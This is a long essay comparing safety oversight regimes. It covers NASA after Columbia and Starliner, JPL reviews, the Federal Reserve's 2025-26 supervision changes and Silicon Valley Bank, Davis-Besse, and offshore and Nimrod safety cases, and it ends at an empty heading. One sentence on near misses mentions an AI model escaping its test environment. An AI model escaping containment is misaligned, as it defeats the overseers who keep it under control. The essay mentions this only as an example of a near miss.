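Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the board that investigated the Columbia accident, told Congress in October 2003 that cost and schedule pressures would return within a year or 18 months, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. He wanted a permanent process in place by then, so that safety would not depend on senior managers stepping in at the last moment.

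NASA first copied the Navy fairly closely. It made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, and he appointed warrant holders to oversee standards and waivers in particular fields. In 2006, NASA administrator Michael Griffin replaced this system with one that works through the engineering organizations at the field centers. A project's chief engineer now works with the project manager and answers to the center's engineering leadership. Separate authorities cover engineering, safety and crew health, and NASA funds them independently of the programs.

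NASA also has a formal dissent process. A person can accept a decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. If they file one, both sides set out the facts they agree on and their separate positions, then take the issue to the next level of management. The dispute can go as high as the administrator.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they worried that foam could damage it. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could take refuge on the space station if that happened. Neither man appealed, and Discovery flew safely. The warning reached the administrator clearly, which had not happened with Columbia, but it did not change the decision. A NASA technical authority can keep a project manager from waiving a requirement, but the administrator can still accept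 the risk.

### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's review boards

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft for NASA, puts its challengers closer to the project. It adopted this approach after losing two Mars missions in 1999. One, the Mars Climate Orbiter, disappeared because some of its navigation figures were in English units instead of metric. Kaplan and Mikes (2016) write in *Risk Management* that JPL's risk staff had concentrated on quality-control checklists and overlooked such errors. JPL then hired the veteran engineer Gentry Lee as chief systems engineer, in effect its chief risk officer.

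The independent experts on JPL's risk review boards meet a project's engineers once or twice a year, and the head of the board meets the project leader every quarter. At the start, Lee has the team list every risk it can think of and make a plan for each. At later meetings, the board reviews those plans and attacks the engineers' design choices and risk estimates. "We tear each other apart," one board member told Kaplan and Mikes. Lee thought this was necessary because JPL's engineers came from the top of their classes at leading universities, and many had never failed at anything.

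JPL's risk function sets the reserves of money and time that each project must hold, can approve or veto new projects, and makes a final recommendation on whether to launch. Kaplan and Mikes contrast this with the banks they studied, where the chief risk officer could play devil's advocate but did not make the decision. They attribute JPL's success largely to the expertise of its reviewers, who know enough to challenge project engineers on technical questions.

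Their account is a case study of an organization they chose partly because its senior managers supported risk management. It does not compare JPL's failure rate before and after Lee arrived. Later evidence is more mixed. Psyche, a JPL mission to a metal-rich asteroid, missed its 2022 launch, and NASA asked outside experts to find out why. NASA (2022) accepted their recommendation that the project review its "unverified failures", meaning faults whose cause nobody had confirmed, and its decisions to use parts with known problems as they were. Review boards exist to question such judgments. However, JPL did not launch the spacecraft before it was ready, and Psyche left Earth in October 2023.

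### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule was a harder test of NASA's reforms. NASA had hired Boeing and SpaceX to fly astronauts to the International Space Station, and it badly wanted two working spacecraft to avoid depending on one company. In June 2024 Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on a trip that NASA expected to last about a week. The capsule leaked helium, and several thrusters failed as it approached the station. Boeing argued that it was safe enough to bring the astronauts home. In August NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned with SpaceX the following March.

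NASA's decision to return Starliner without its crew went against the schedule, the contractor and the agency's own hopes for the program. Engineers did not understand the thruster failures well enough to estimate the odds, so Starliner's safe landing doesn't show that NASA was wrong to keep the crew off it.

NASA's decisions before the Starliner flight, and its classification of what happened, look much worse. An independent team that NASA set up in February 2025 found hardware failures, gaps in testing and qualification, leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns that together "posed unacceptable risks to crew safety", according to its report, as quoted by Smithsonian magazine. Jared Isaacman, the new NASA administrator, published the findings on February 19, 2026, and said that Starliner's design had serious faults but that the most troubling failures were in decision-making and leadership.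 According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, he traced the mistakes back to the start of the program and promised changes in NASA's leadership.

Two of the findings closely resemble those from the Columbia investigation. Starliner also had problems on its uncrewed test flights in 2019 and 2022, and Isaacman believes the investigations of those flights did not get to the root cause or act on it sufficiently, The Space Review reports. Shuttle managers had likewise come to see repeated foam strikes as normal. NASA also failed at first to classify the 2024 flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Isaacman blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights on track, according to ClickOrlando (2026). The Columbia board had wanted an independent authority to decide what counts as an anomaly because a program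 under pressure has a reason to understate a problem.

Isaacman was judging decisions made before he took charge, and the investigators had the benefit of hindsight. Still, NASA had separate technical authorities and a written dissent process throughout, as well as the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967 and which can only advise. None of these safeguards prevented the failures the investigators described. The safeguards were designed mainly to protect engineers from a project manager in a hurry, but much of the pressure on Starliner came from an aim NASA's leaders shared.

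### Slow schedules and known physics

The separation has worked best where reviewers have funding the project cannot cut, enough expertise to argue with its engineers, and a say before anything irreversible happens. The people who want to proceed have to provide evidence that it is safe. A technical authority could still be too cautious, because it does not bear the consequences of delay, and neither the Navy's record nor JPL's shows how many safe projects were delayed.

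These organizations also gave their reviewers power only after a disaster. Lee believed JPL would never have given him his authority without the earlier failures. The Navy makes staff listen each year to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing so that they remember Thresher.

The main objection to copying the Navy and JPL is that their circumstances were unusually favorable. The Navy is the only customer for its submarines, and no competitor can get ahead by launching first if it holds one back for a month. Its engineers also know how seawater affects a bad pipe joint. They refined the SUBSAFE requirements over eleven years and 37 rounds of changes before collecting them in a manual in 1974. JPL's experts can meet once or twice a year because, as Kaplan and Mikes note, the laws of physics do not change during a project. An investment bank's risks can change with each trade,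 and Kaplan and Mikes conclude that reviews have to keep pace.

The objection is weaker than it appears, because Thresher was the most advanced submarine of its day and the Navy has since extended SUBSAFE to computer-controlled steering. But the main hazard, water entering the hull, was an old one. When engineers don't yet know what a safe design requires, a technical authority has few requirements to enforce. It can still refuse to approve a system until someone produces convincing evidence that it is safe, but it has to decide what evidence would be enough.

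## What happens when supervisors review outcomes instead of paperwork?

Bank examiners don't have time to look at everything, so they must divide their time between checking whether a bank follows sound procedures and estimating how much it could lose. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told its examiners to spend less time on procedures and more on potential losses. The case of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 under the Fed's supervision, can be used to test whether this change is wise.

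### Results, exposure and goals

A bank with $15 billion of capital might put $100 billion of its depositors' money into long-term government bonds. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. If the bank's bonds lose about 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, an increase of two and a half points would cost the bank $15 billion, all of its capital.

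An examiner reviewing paperwork would check that the board had approved a policy on interest-rate risk, that the risk committee had met and that someone had tested the bank's models. A bank could pass all these checks and still be at risk from rising rates. An examiner reviewing outcomes would look at profits and losses and, while rates stayed low, would see steady income from a very safe borrower. To find the risk, an examiner has to review exposure, meaning how much the bank would lose if rates rose.

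People use "outcomes" to mean results, exposure, or rules written as goals. A goal-based rule might require a bank to be able to survive a three-percentage-point rise in interest rates but let it decide how. Such a rule doesn't specify what the examiner must review, so a lazy examiner could enforce it by asking for a signed statement that the bank had met the goal.

Regulators often contrast "prescriptive" rules with "performance-based" ones, but a US National Academies committee found that people used both labels inconsistently (*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, 2018). It proposed instead classifying rules by whether they require a means or an end, and whether they cover one component or the whole hazard. A pipeline regulator, for example, could specify the thickness of the steel, set a pressure that the steel must withstand, require the operator to run a program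 for finding and managing risks, or hold the operator liable for any spill. The committee did not recommend one type of rule over the others, and it noted that rules meant to prevent rare accidents are hard to test.

The same rarity can mislead a regulator who judges a plant by its results. A plant with a 1 percent chance of a major accident each year has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.99 to the tenth power). A plant with a 10 percent chance each year still has about a 35 percent chance of doing the same. A regulator who starts out thinking a plant is equally likely to be either kind should therefore become only 72 percent confident that it is the safer kind after ten years without a major accident.

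Watching many plants helps somewhat. Fifty plants with a 1 percent yearly risk should have about five accidents in a decade, so the regulator might notice if the whole industry became much more dangerous, but it still wouldn't know which plant would have the next accident. Near misses are more common than accidents, and a reviewer can learn more from them, whether they involve a stuck valve or an AI model that gets out of its test environment without doing damage.

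Supervisors who review a bank's exposure don't have to wait for a disaster, but someone has to think of the right scenario and estimate the damage. They can calculate how much a change in interest rates would affect the value of the bank's bonds, while no formula exists for what a badly run IT department will eventually cost the bank.

### What auditors ask companies to fix

Safety auditors usually end a report with a list of corrective actions, which shows what they notice. In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) analyzed more than 300 corrective actions from about 70 audits. Most dealt with documents, records and other parts of the safety management system, and few would have changed a physical hazard or the way people did dangerous work. The researchers argue that such audits reassure an organization without addressing its serious problems.

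The study fits Rae and Provan's view that much safety work has little to do with preventing injuries, but Rae worked on both, so it isn't independent support. The researchers read what the auditors wrote and did not inspect the sites themselves, so they can't tell how many serious hazards the auditors missed. Some sites may have had few, and an auditor who sees a missing guard on a machine may get it replaced that afternoon and never write it up. Still, a manager who reads only the auditors' list will learn far more about the company's documents than about hazards that could kill someone.

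### The Federal Reserve's new instructions

Bankers have long made a similar complaint about their examiners. When Fed examiners find a serious deficiency at a bank, they issue a confidential finding called a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank must fix the problem, and if the problem is bad enough, the Fed can also lower the bank's rating or take enforcement action.

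In a memo dated October 29, 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, the acting heads of the Fed's supervision division told examiners to shift their focus to material financial risks and not to give "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" that pose no such risk (Aiken and Williams, 2025). The Fed published the memo on November 18.

Federal Reserve examiners can now raise smaller problems as observations, which do not bind the bank. If a bank's internal auditors are competent and have confirmed that it fixed a problem, examiners generally accept this instead of checking again, and they close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts. The Fed also cut back on horizontal reviews, in which examiners study the same subject at many banks at once. When examiners set a bank's overall rating, they are not allowed to give management quality more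 weight than the other components.

The October memo left open how serious a problem had to be. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) set the thresholds in April. Examiners could issue a finding on safety grounds only if a deficiency had already done significant harm to the bank's finances or would, if left alone, create "a significant probability of significant harm". An enforcement action over an unsafe practice required an abnormal probability of abnormal harm, with "abnormal" meaning substantially higher than significant. If a bank found a problem itself and promptly began a reasonable repair, examiners would normally record only an observation. The Fed posted a further version on September 24, 2026.

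In February 2026 the Fed began reviewing every outstanding safety-related finding under the new standard, and it planned to settle the clear-cut cases by the end of March and the harder ones by mid-July, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Pivots Supervision Toward Core Financial Stability*. It is also reducing its supervision staff by 30 percent by the end of 2026. Most of that reduction comes from not replacing people who leave (Rugaber and Sweet, 2025, *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines*). Two other federal bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, adopted a similar focus on material financial risks in August 2026 (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

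### Bowman's case and Barr's

Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025, is responsible for the change. She argues that examiners had drifted away from the risks that make banks fail. Early in 2025 she pointed out that most large banks met the Fed's expectations for capital and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand), yet only a third had satisfactory ratings in every category. She questioned whether examiners were giving too much weight to nonfinancial matters. When the Fed published the memo, she said the new approach was "sharpening" its focus, not narrowing it (Federal Reserve press release, 2025).

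There is a good case for this, because an examiner who writes up forty problems of very different importance leaves the bank to guess which one matters. Bowman's principles also require examiners to describe each deficiency clearly enough that a typical bank employee could tell what was wrong and what would fix it. Campbell (2026), in *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*, reports that an inspector general found Fed staff took "several months" to update their assessments after banks had resolved the issues.

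Michael Barr, who held the job before Bowman, criticized the changes in a speech on the day the memo came out. He said that growing pressure to weaken supervision would make it harder for examiners to act before too much risk had built up. He expected a much smaller staff to respond more slowly, issue fewer findings and be less able to look ahead. He said the Fed had needed nearly a decade after the 2008 crisis to learn how to supervise complex banks, and that this capacity was now "being gutted, practically overnight", as quoted in American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*.

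Bowman and Barr both want examiners to act early. They disagree about whether weak procedures are an early sign of losses or mostly a distraction from them, and Bowman's figures on ratings are consistent with either view. When a bank has plenty of capital but poor controls, its examiners may be focusing on trivial problems, or they may have caught a serious one before it caused losses. Commonwealth Bank of Australia's failing audit grades, for example, must have looked like a procedural matter until the lawsuit.

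The threshold from April 2026 also fits rare disasters poorly. Suppose a flaw has a 1 percent chance each year of destroying a bank. Ranking risks by probability times harm would put this one near the top, but an examiner who must show that both the probability and the harm are significant may struggle to convince a skeptical boss that 1 percent qualifies. However, the principles let examiners escalate a material risk that existing tools do not address, and they allow the vice chair to grant exceptions.

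Bowman has also described the change as one of attitude. In May 2026 she said that supervisors have traditionally asked "Why should we allow this?" when they might have asked "Why shouldn't we?", according to Roland (2026) in *US Fed changing bank supervision to flag significant flaws, Bowman says*. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA to do the opposite and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed. "Why shouldn't we?" is a reasonable default for the thousands of ordinary decisions a bank makes and can later reverse, but it is less reassuring when a mistake could bring the bank down in two days.

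### Better ratings in a calm year

By June 2026, bank ratings and supervisory findings had moved in the direction Bowman wanted. Campbell (2026) reports in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that about 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. Outstanding findings at small and regional banks fell notably in 2025, to roughly their level before the bank failures of 2023. Findings at large banks fell in the second half of the year. The eight largest US banks had 121 outstanding findings at the end of 2025, or about 15 each, according to figures in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*.

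None of this shows that banks became safer. The Fed attributes the jump in ratings in January 2026 to a new definition of "well managed". Its count of findings will also fall as it closes or downgrades old ones that miss the new threshold, but relabeling a finding as an observation does not fix the underlying problem, such as an unreliable backup system. The Fed's account of that review does not give the number of findings closed or downgraded.

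Banks' finances looked healthy at the end of 2025. More than 99 percent of banks were well capitalized, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), and unrealized losses on their available-for-sale securities had fallen to $98 billion, less than a third of the 2022 peak. But those losses shrink when bond prices recover, regardless of what examiners do, and the reform has not yet been through a bad year. Even after one, outsiders would struggle to judge the reform, because they would need to know which risks the Fed had dropped, and its findings about banks are confidential.

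The Fed still examines banks for operational problems, though some of the criticism might suggest otherwise. Cybersecurity and changes to banks' technology remain among its priorities for large banks in 2026. IT and operational risk was the largest category of findings at small and regional banks. Examiners can still pursue operational problems if they can link them to a serious financial loss.

### Silicon Valley Bank

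Like the imaginary bank with too many bonds, Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. It also had nervous depositors, many of them technology companies backed by the same kind of investor, and 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and tried to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Regulators closed it on March 10.

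According to the Fed's April 2023 review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The Fed put much of the blame on the bank's managers, but it also faulted supervisors for being slow to see the problems and slow to act on those they saw. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, quotes passages from the review showing that examiners spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action on the bank's board, risk management, technology, liquidity, suppliers and internal audit, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

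In 2026 Bowman hired a consulting firm, Starling, to look again at the Fed's supervision of SVB. Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the run. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Starling blamed a "long-standing culture of risk aversion" in which examiners believed that doing nothing was safer for them personally than acting and being wrong. Artinger and colleagues found the same motive among German public managers.

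Starling's second set of findings, which Bowman described to Congress in testimony published on November 30, seems to conflict with the first. Starling found that supervisors had taken substantial action but had not fixed the bank's vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). Starling blamed the division of authority between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks. The two accounts are compatible if examiners wrote many findings but nobody was willing or clearly entitled to make the bank sell its bonds or raise capital while it still could.

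Both reviews came from people with something at stake. Barr oversaw the 2023 review, though he had been the Fed's top bank supervisor for the eight months before Silicon Valley Bank failed. His review partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision that the Fed had adopted after a 2018 law. Bowman voted for those looser rules, and Starling found that they did not cause the delays. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that Starling seemed to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, the former Fed official who designed the rules. Campbell (2026) notes in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that Starling's first findings mostly assess what three earlier government reviews had concluded. The Fed announced these findings without releasing the full report, so outsiders could not check the evidence.

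The basic facts are undisputed and partly support Bowman. Banks may carry bonds they plan to hold to maturity at roughly what they paid for them, which hid much of Silicon Valley Bank's loss. Under the April 2026 principles, a loss counts as significant harm if it leaves a bank less than well capitalized at market prices. Silicon Valley Bank's unrealized losses exceeded its capital, so it would have failed that test. An examiner could have said so in one sentence, whereas an enforcement action covering six areas took seven months to write.

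March 2022 is a harder test, because an examiner who wanted to act on the danger of a four-point rise in rates would have been contradicting her own employer's forecast. The Fed had only just begun to raise rates, and its policymakers' median forecast for the end of the year was 1.9 percent, but the actual rate was above 4 percent. The new principles require evidence that an estimate of probability is plausible, and an examiner who is afraid of being wrong could treat that requirement as one more reason to wait. She would do better to ask what such a rise would do to the bank, however unlikely it seemed, and whether the bank could survive it.

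The case also supports Barr's view that poor procedures can be a warning. The bank had no chief risk officer for a long period while its exposure was becoming dangerous. An examiner who dismissed the vacancy as a governance matter would have missed one of the better clues that nobody senior at the bank was calculating the risk.

But the examiners already had clues; they lacked a quick way to turn them into a decision. The Fed now requires examination teams to report every month, directly to the heads of supervision, any matter on which they were unsure whether to act. In October 2026 it also announced that it would reorganize supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). These measures address the delay more directly than the shift from procedures to financial risk does. Whether they work will depend on what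 the leaders do with forty uncertain reports a month and fewer people to follow them up.

### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used data on how Fed supervisors spent their time to show that the largest banks in each Fed district got more attention than their size and complexity could explain. A medium-sized bank may rank among the largest in one district while a similar bank ranks much lower in another, so the researchers compared such banks. Those that got extra attention had less risky loans and steadier earnings and suffered less in downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or make less profit.

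The comparison avoids the bias that comes from supervisors watching troubled banks most closely, but it isn't an experiment. Running the most prominent bank in a region might make managers more cautious for reasons unrelated to supervision.

In 1983, during the savings and loan crisis, a regional office that supervised savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left instead of moving. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that examinations became less frequent, and that institutions in the region took more risks and failed more often than comparable ones elsewhere. The office lost a much larger share of its staff than the Fed is losing, and lost them suddenly, so there is little reason to expect the same result in 2027.

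These two studies support Barr's position on staffing. They provide little evidence about Bowman's instructions, because neither compares an hour spent examining a bank's procedures with an hour spent examining its exposure. If examiners were wasting a third of their time, the Fed could cut 30 percent of them without weakening supervision, but it has published no measurement showing that they were.

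### Who checks the supervisors?

Examiners who are told to use more judgment have more room to be wrong. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises more than 100 banks, has dealt with this by setting up a second-line unit for its own supervisors in 2020. According to ECB Banking Supervision's *Supervising with a learning mindset* (2026), the unit reports directly to the chair of the board that oversees supervision. It suggests which risks the ECB should concentrate on and compares the conclusions that different teams have reached about their banks.

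Each year a team assesses its bank and proposes requirements, such as how much capital the bank should hold. Before the board approves them, the second line compares the proposals with those for other banks. If two banks have the same weakness and only one team proposes to address it, the second line raises the difference with both teams. They may change their minds, but they still decide how to handle their banks. The second line also reviews completed work. For example, after the ECB finished a two-year inspection of risky corporate lending at 12 banks, the second line identified weaknesses in how the ECB had governed and staffed the project.

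A unit like this might have helped with Silicon Valley Bank. Someone comparing banks would have quickly seen how unusual it was to have 94 percent of deposits uninsured, and an examiner who worried about acting alone could have pointed to the comparison. The Fed is cutting back on horizontal reviews, which reduces its ability to make such comparisons, although it still allows the reviews when it judges that their benefits exceed their cost. But a unit that exists to keep teams consistent may also persuade the one worried team to drop its concern.

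The ECB is describing its own work, and it gives no figures on how often the second line changed a team's conclusion or whether the changed conclusions were better. It says the unit has begun to assess whether banks fix the problems that supervisors find. The ECB is moving in much the same direction as the Fed, with shorter inspections and findings limited to critical matters, and it has added a check on its supervisors' judgment at the same time.

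### Good indicators and a hole in the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a similar reform a quarter of a century earlier, when it introduced its Reactor Oversight Process at plants across the country in April 2000. Plants report indicators such as unplanned shutdowns and leaks of cooling water, and inspectors grade any problem they find by how much it raises the risk of an accident. The grades run from green through white and yellow to red. A plant that stays green gets a basic program of inspections, and a plant with worse grades gets more. The reform was meant to stop inspectors from treating every violation alike, which is close to what Bowman wants at the Fed.

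In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding back the very high-pressure water in the reactor. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling systems.

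The plant's indicators had been green. Its leak rate had crept up but stayed under the limit, and that indicator measured how much water was escaping, not the damage to the steel. No indicator tracked the rust that kept clogging filters on radiation monitors inside the building, which staff had to change far more often than usual, or the boric acid that had built up on the lid for years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the corrosion but had inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant.

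It would be unfair to blame all this on the new system. It was less than two years old, the corrosion had probably begun well before it, and the older, more procedural inspections missed the corrosion too. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and had little reason to send more inspectors. The case shows how a good record can make a regulator less vigilant, though one plant can't show how often green indicators mislead.

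The NRC nevertheless came close to finding the hole sooner. In 2001, after operators of other plants had found cracked nozzles, NRC staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of December. The owner wanted to wait for its planned spring refueling, and the NRC agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the owner the cost had strongly influenced the decision. He also criticized the NRC for in effect demanding absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant, when it should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

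## Does arguing that a system is safe work better than completing a checklist?

According to the inspector general, the regulator of Davis-Besse acted as if it had to prove the plant was dangerous. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the owner, who has to argue from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A company that completes a checklist has done what the regulator asked, even if its plant has a hazard that no item mentions. To write a safety case, the company has to look for the hazards in its own plant, say how it will control them and explain why those controls are enough. If it misses a hazard, it hasn't shown that the plant is safe, and a reviewer who notices can reject the safety case.

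### A fire pump and a diver

Suppose a company wants to run a gas compressor on an offshore platform where sixty people live. A very small safety case might look like this:

- Top claim: a fire in the compressor room will not kill anyone in the living quarters.
  - Subclaim 1: water sprays will contain the fire. Evidence: in twelve monthly tests, the fire pump started within seconds of the alarm and delivered enough water.
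  - Subclaim 2: the living quarters will stay free of smoke until everyone has left. Evidence: engineers calculate that the walls and air vents will keep smoke out for an hour, and in drills everyone reached the lifeboats in twenty minutes.

A reviewer asks whether the pump ever fails to start automatically and learns that the crew switch it to manual whenever divers are working under the platform, because its intake could suck in a diver. If a fire broke out during a dive, someone would have to run past the compressor room to start the pump.

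The reviewer has found a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. The test results are accurate, but the pump was on automatic in every test, so they don't cover days when divers are in the water. The company could put a guard over the intake and leave the pump on automatic, or shut down the compressor during dives. If it does neither, it has to give up the claim.

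A checklist for the same platform might cover whether there is a fire pump, whether the crew test it every month and whether it passed the last test. The answer to all three is yes. The diving team may also have a checklist, on which "pump switched to manual" is the right answer.

This defeater occurred on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on the night of July 6, 1988. The fire pumps were on manual because of diving work, and nobody managed to start them after the platform caught fire.

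### From Piper Alpha to the safety case regulations

On the day of the Piper Alpha disaster, workers took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing. When another pump failed, they started this one, and the vapor that leaked out exploded. The disaster killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, that regulations should require the operator of each installation to submit a safety case. The safety case would have to demonstrate that the operator had identified the major hazards and provided appropriate controls.

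Britain adopted safety case regulations for offshore installations in November 1992, and they took effect the following May. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation unless the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had accepted its safety case. In it, the company has to show that it has reduced the risk of a major accident to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts generally take this to mean that a company must adopt an effective precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk.

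### The regulator's first evaluation

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) is the fullest early account of what the new system did. By the end of March 1995, HSE's assessors had sent companies 588 written objections that would or might prevent acceptance of a safety case. In a small sample of cases, about 10 percent of objections led to tangible safety improvements. Companies resolved the rest by clarifying their arguments or sending more information.

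Some of the improvements were substantial. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to protect the route to its lifeboats from heat. After HSE objected that the owner of a drilling rig had not shown the risks to be tolerable, the owner withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE argued that the indirect effect might be at least as large, because companies that expect an assessor to probe their case have a reason to fix problems before the assessment. This is plausible, but HSE had no way to measure the effect.

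The evaluation's main safety figure is a 70 percent reduction in predicted risk. HSE compared the expected deaths before and after planned improvements at thirteen installations whose safety cases contained enough numbers. The total fell from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction. The companies and their contractors made these predictions, which included the effects of work not yet done.

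The starting figure also looks too high to represent the industry. The thirteen installations had about 8 percent of the offshore workforce. At the same rate, the whole workforce would have suffered about 50 deaths a year, equivalent to a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Actual deaths were far lower, so either these installations were unusually dangerous or the companies used models that overstated the risk they were about to reduce.

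HSE estimated that complying with the regulations would cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of its forecast. Companies had trouble separating this spending from what they would have spent after Piper Alpha anyway.

Much of the remaining evidence was opinion. Researchers at Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies, who mostly supported the regulations, but only nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Most of the others credited Cullen's report. The researchers also surveyed 1,102 offshore workers, and 72% said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But more than one in five wrongly thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, so some of that confidence was based on a misunderstanding of the system.

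### Opinions, accidents and leaks

Later official reviews have also relied heavily on opinion. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) gathered evidence for HSE on a revised version of the regulations. It asked companies, workers' safety representatives and HSE inspectors whether a safety case was the most effective way to manage major hazards offshore. Of the 49 people who answered, 45 agreed, and Burger concluded that the system was still "fit for purpose". HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020) then recommended keeping the regulations.

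These people know the industry well, but most had spent years writing or assessing safety cases, and few could have compared them with another system. The one person who strongly disagreed, from a company operating production platforms, said that the whole safety management system, not "one safety case that few people read", controls hazards.

The North Sea accident record is only weak evidence that safety cases work better. *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* (Hopkins, 2013) reports a comparison by the risk specialist Robin Pitblado. Two North Sea disasters in the 1980s each killed more than a hundred people: the capsizing of the Alexander Kielland rig off Norway in 1980, and Piper Alpha. Britain and Norway both introduced safety case systems in the early 1990s, and no such disaster occurred in the 25 years after Piper Alpha. Pitblado and Hopkins both consider the numbers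 too small to rely on, and they are right. If the yearly risk had stayed the same from 1980 through 2013, there would still be about a 15 percent chance of both disasters happening before 1993. Starting the count in the year of a disaster also biases the comparison in favor of the new system.

In 2011 the European Commission estimated that the British regulations had halved the risk of a major accident, because injuries and deaths had fallen by half. Hopkins rejects this reasoning because companies have often had very low injury rates just before a disaster. An employer can prevent many minor injuries, such as sprained ankles, without reducing the risk of an explosion.

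Leaks are a better measure, because a major fire or explosion on a platform often begins with escaping oil or gas. Hopkins found that significant and major leaks in British waters had fallen by at least half since 1992, though the improvement seemed to stop around 2006 and small leaks showed no consistent trend. He also cites figures for 2007 to 2009 in which Norway had fewer fires, collisions and losses of well control, relative to the size of its industry, than the United States, which had no safety case system at the time.

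The leak figures are the best evidence that British platforms became safer under the regulations. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the safety cases, because companies were also replacing equipment and applying other lessons from Piper Alpha. Britain introduced similar rules for hazardous plants on land in 1999. A 2006 study for HSE found no direct evidence that these rules had reduced the risk of major accidents, but noted that such accidents are too rare for a statistical effect to be expected.

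### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate. According to his report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes a passage from the report saying that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had missed the key dangers.

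Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that the safety case therefore became a paperwork and "tick-box" exercise. He also believed that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash.

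The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case already believed the aircraft was safe, so they had little reason to look for evidence that it wasn't. The document then gave everyone else another reason to believe it was safe. Completing a checklist at least involves no claim about hazards that aren't on it, whereas writing a safety case means claiming to have found the important ones.

The Nimrod is one case, and the government ordered the review because the aircraft had crashed. The Air Force already depended on this old aircraft, so an honest argument that it was unsafe would have disrupted operations. A company that finds a flaw during design, by contrast, can often fix it cheaply.

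### Leveson's criticism and Wilkinson's reply

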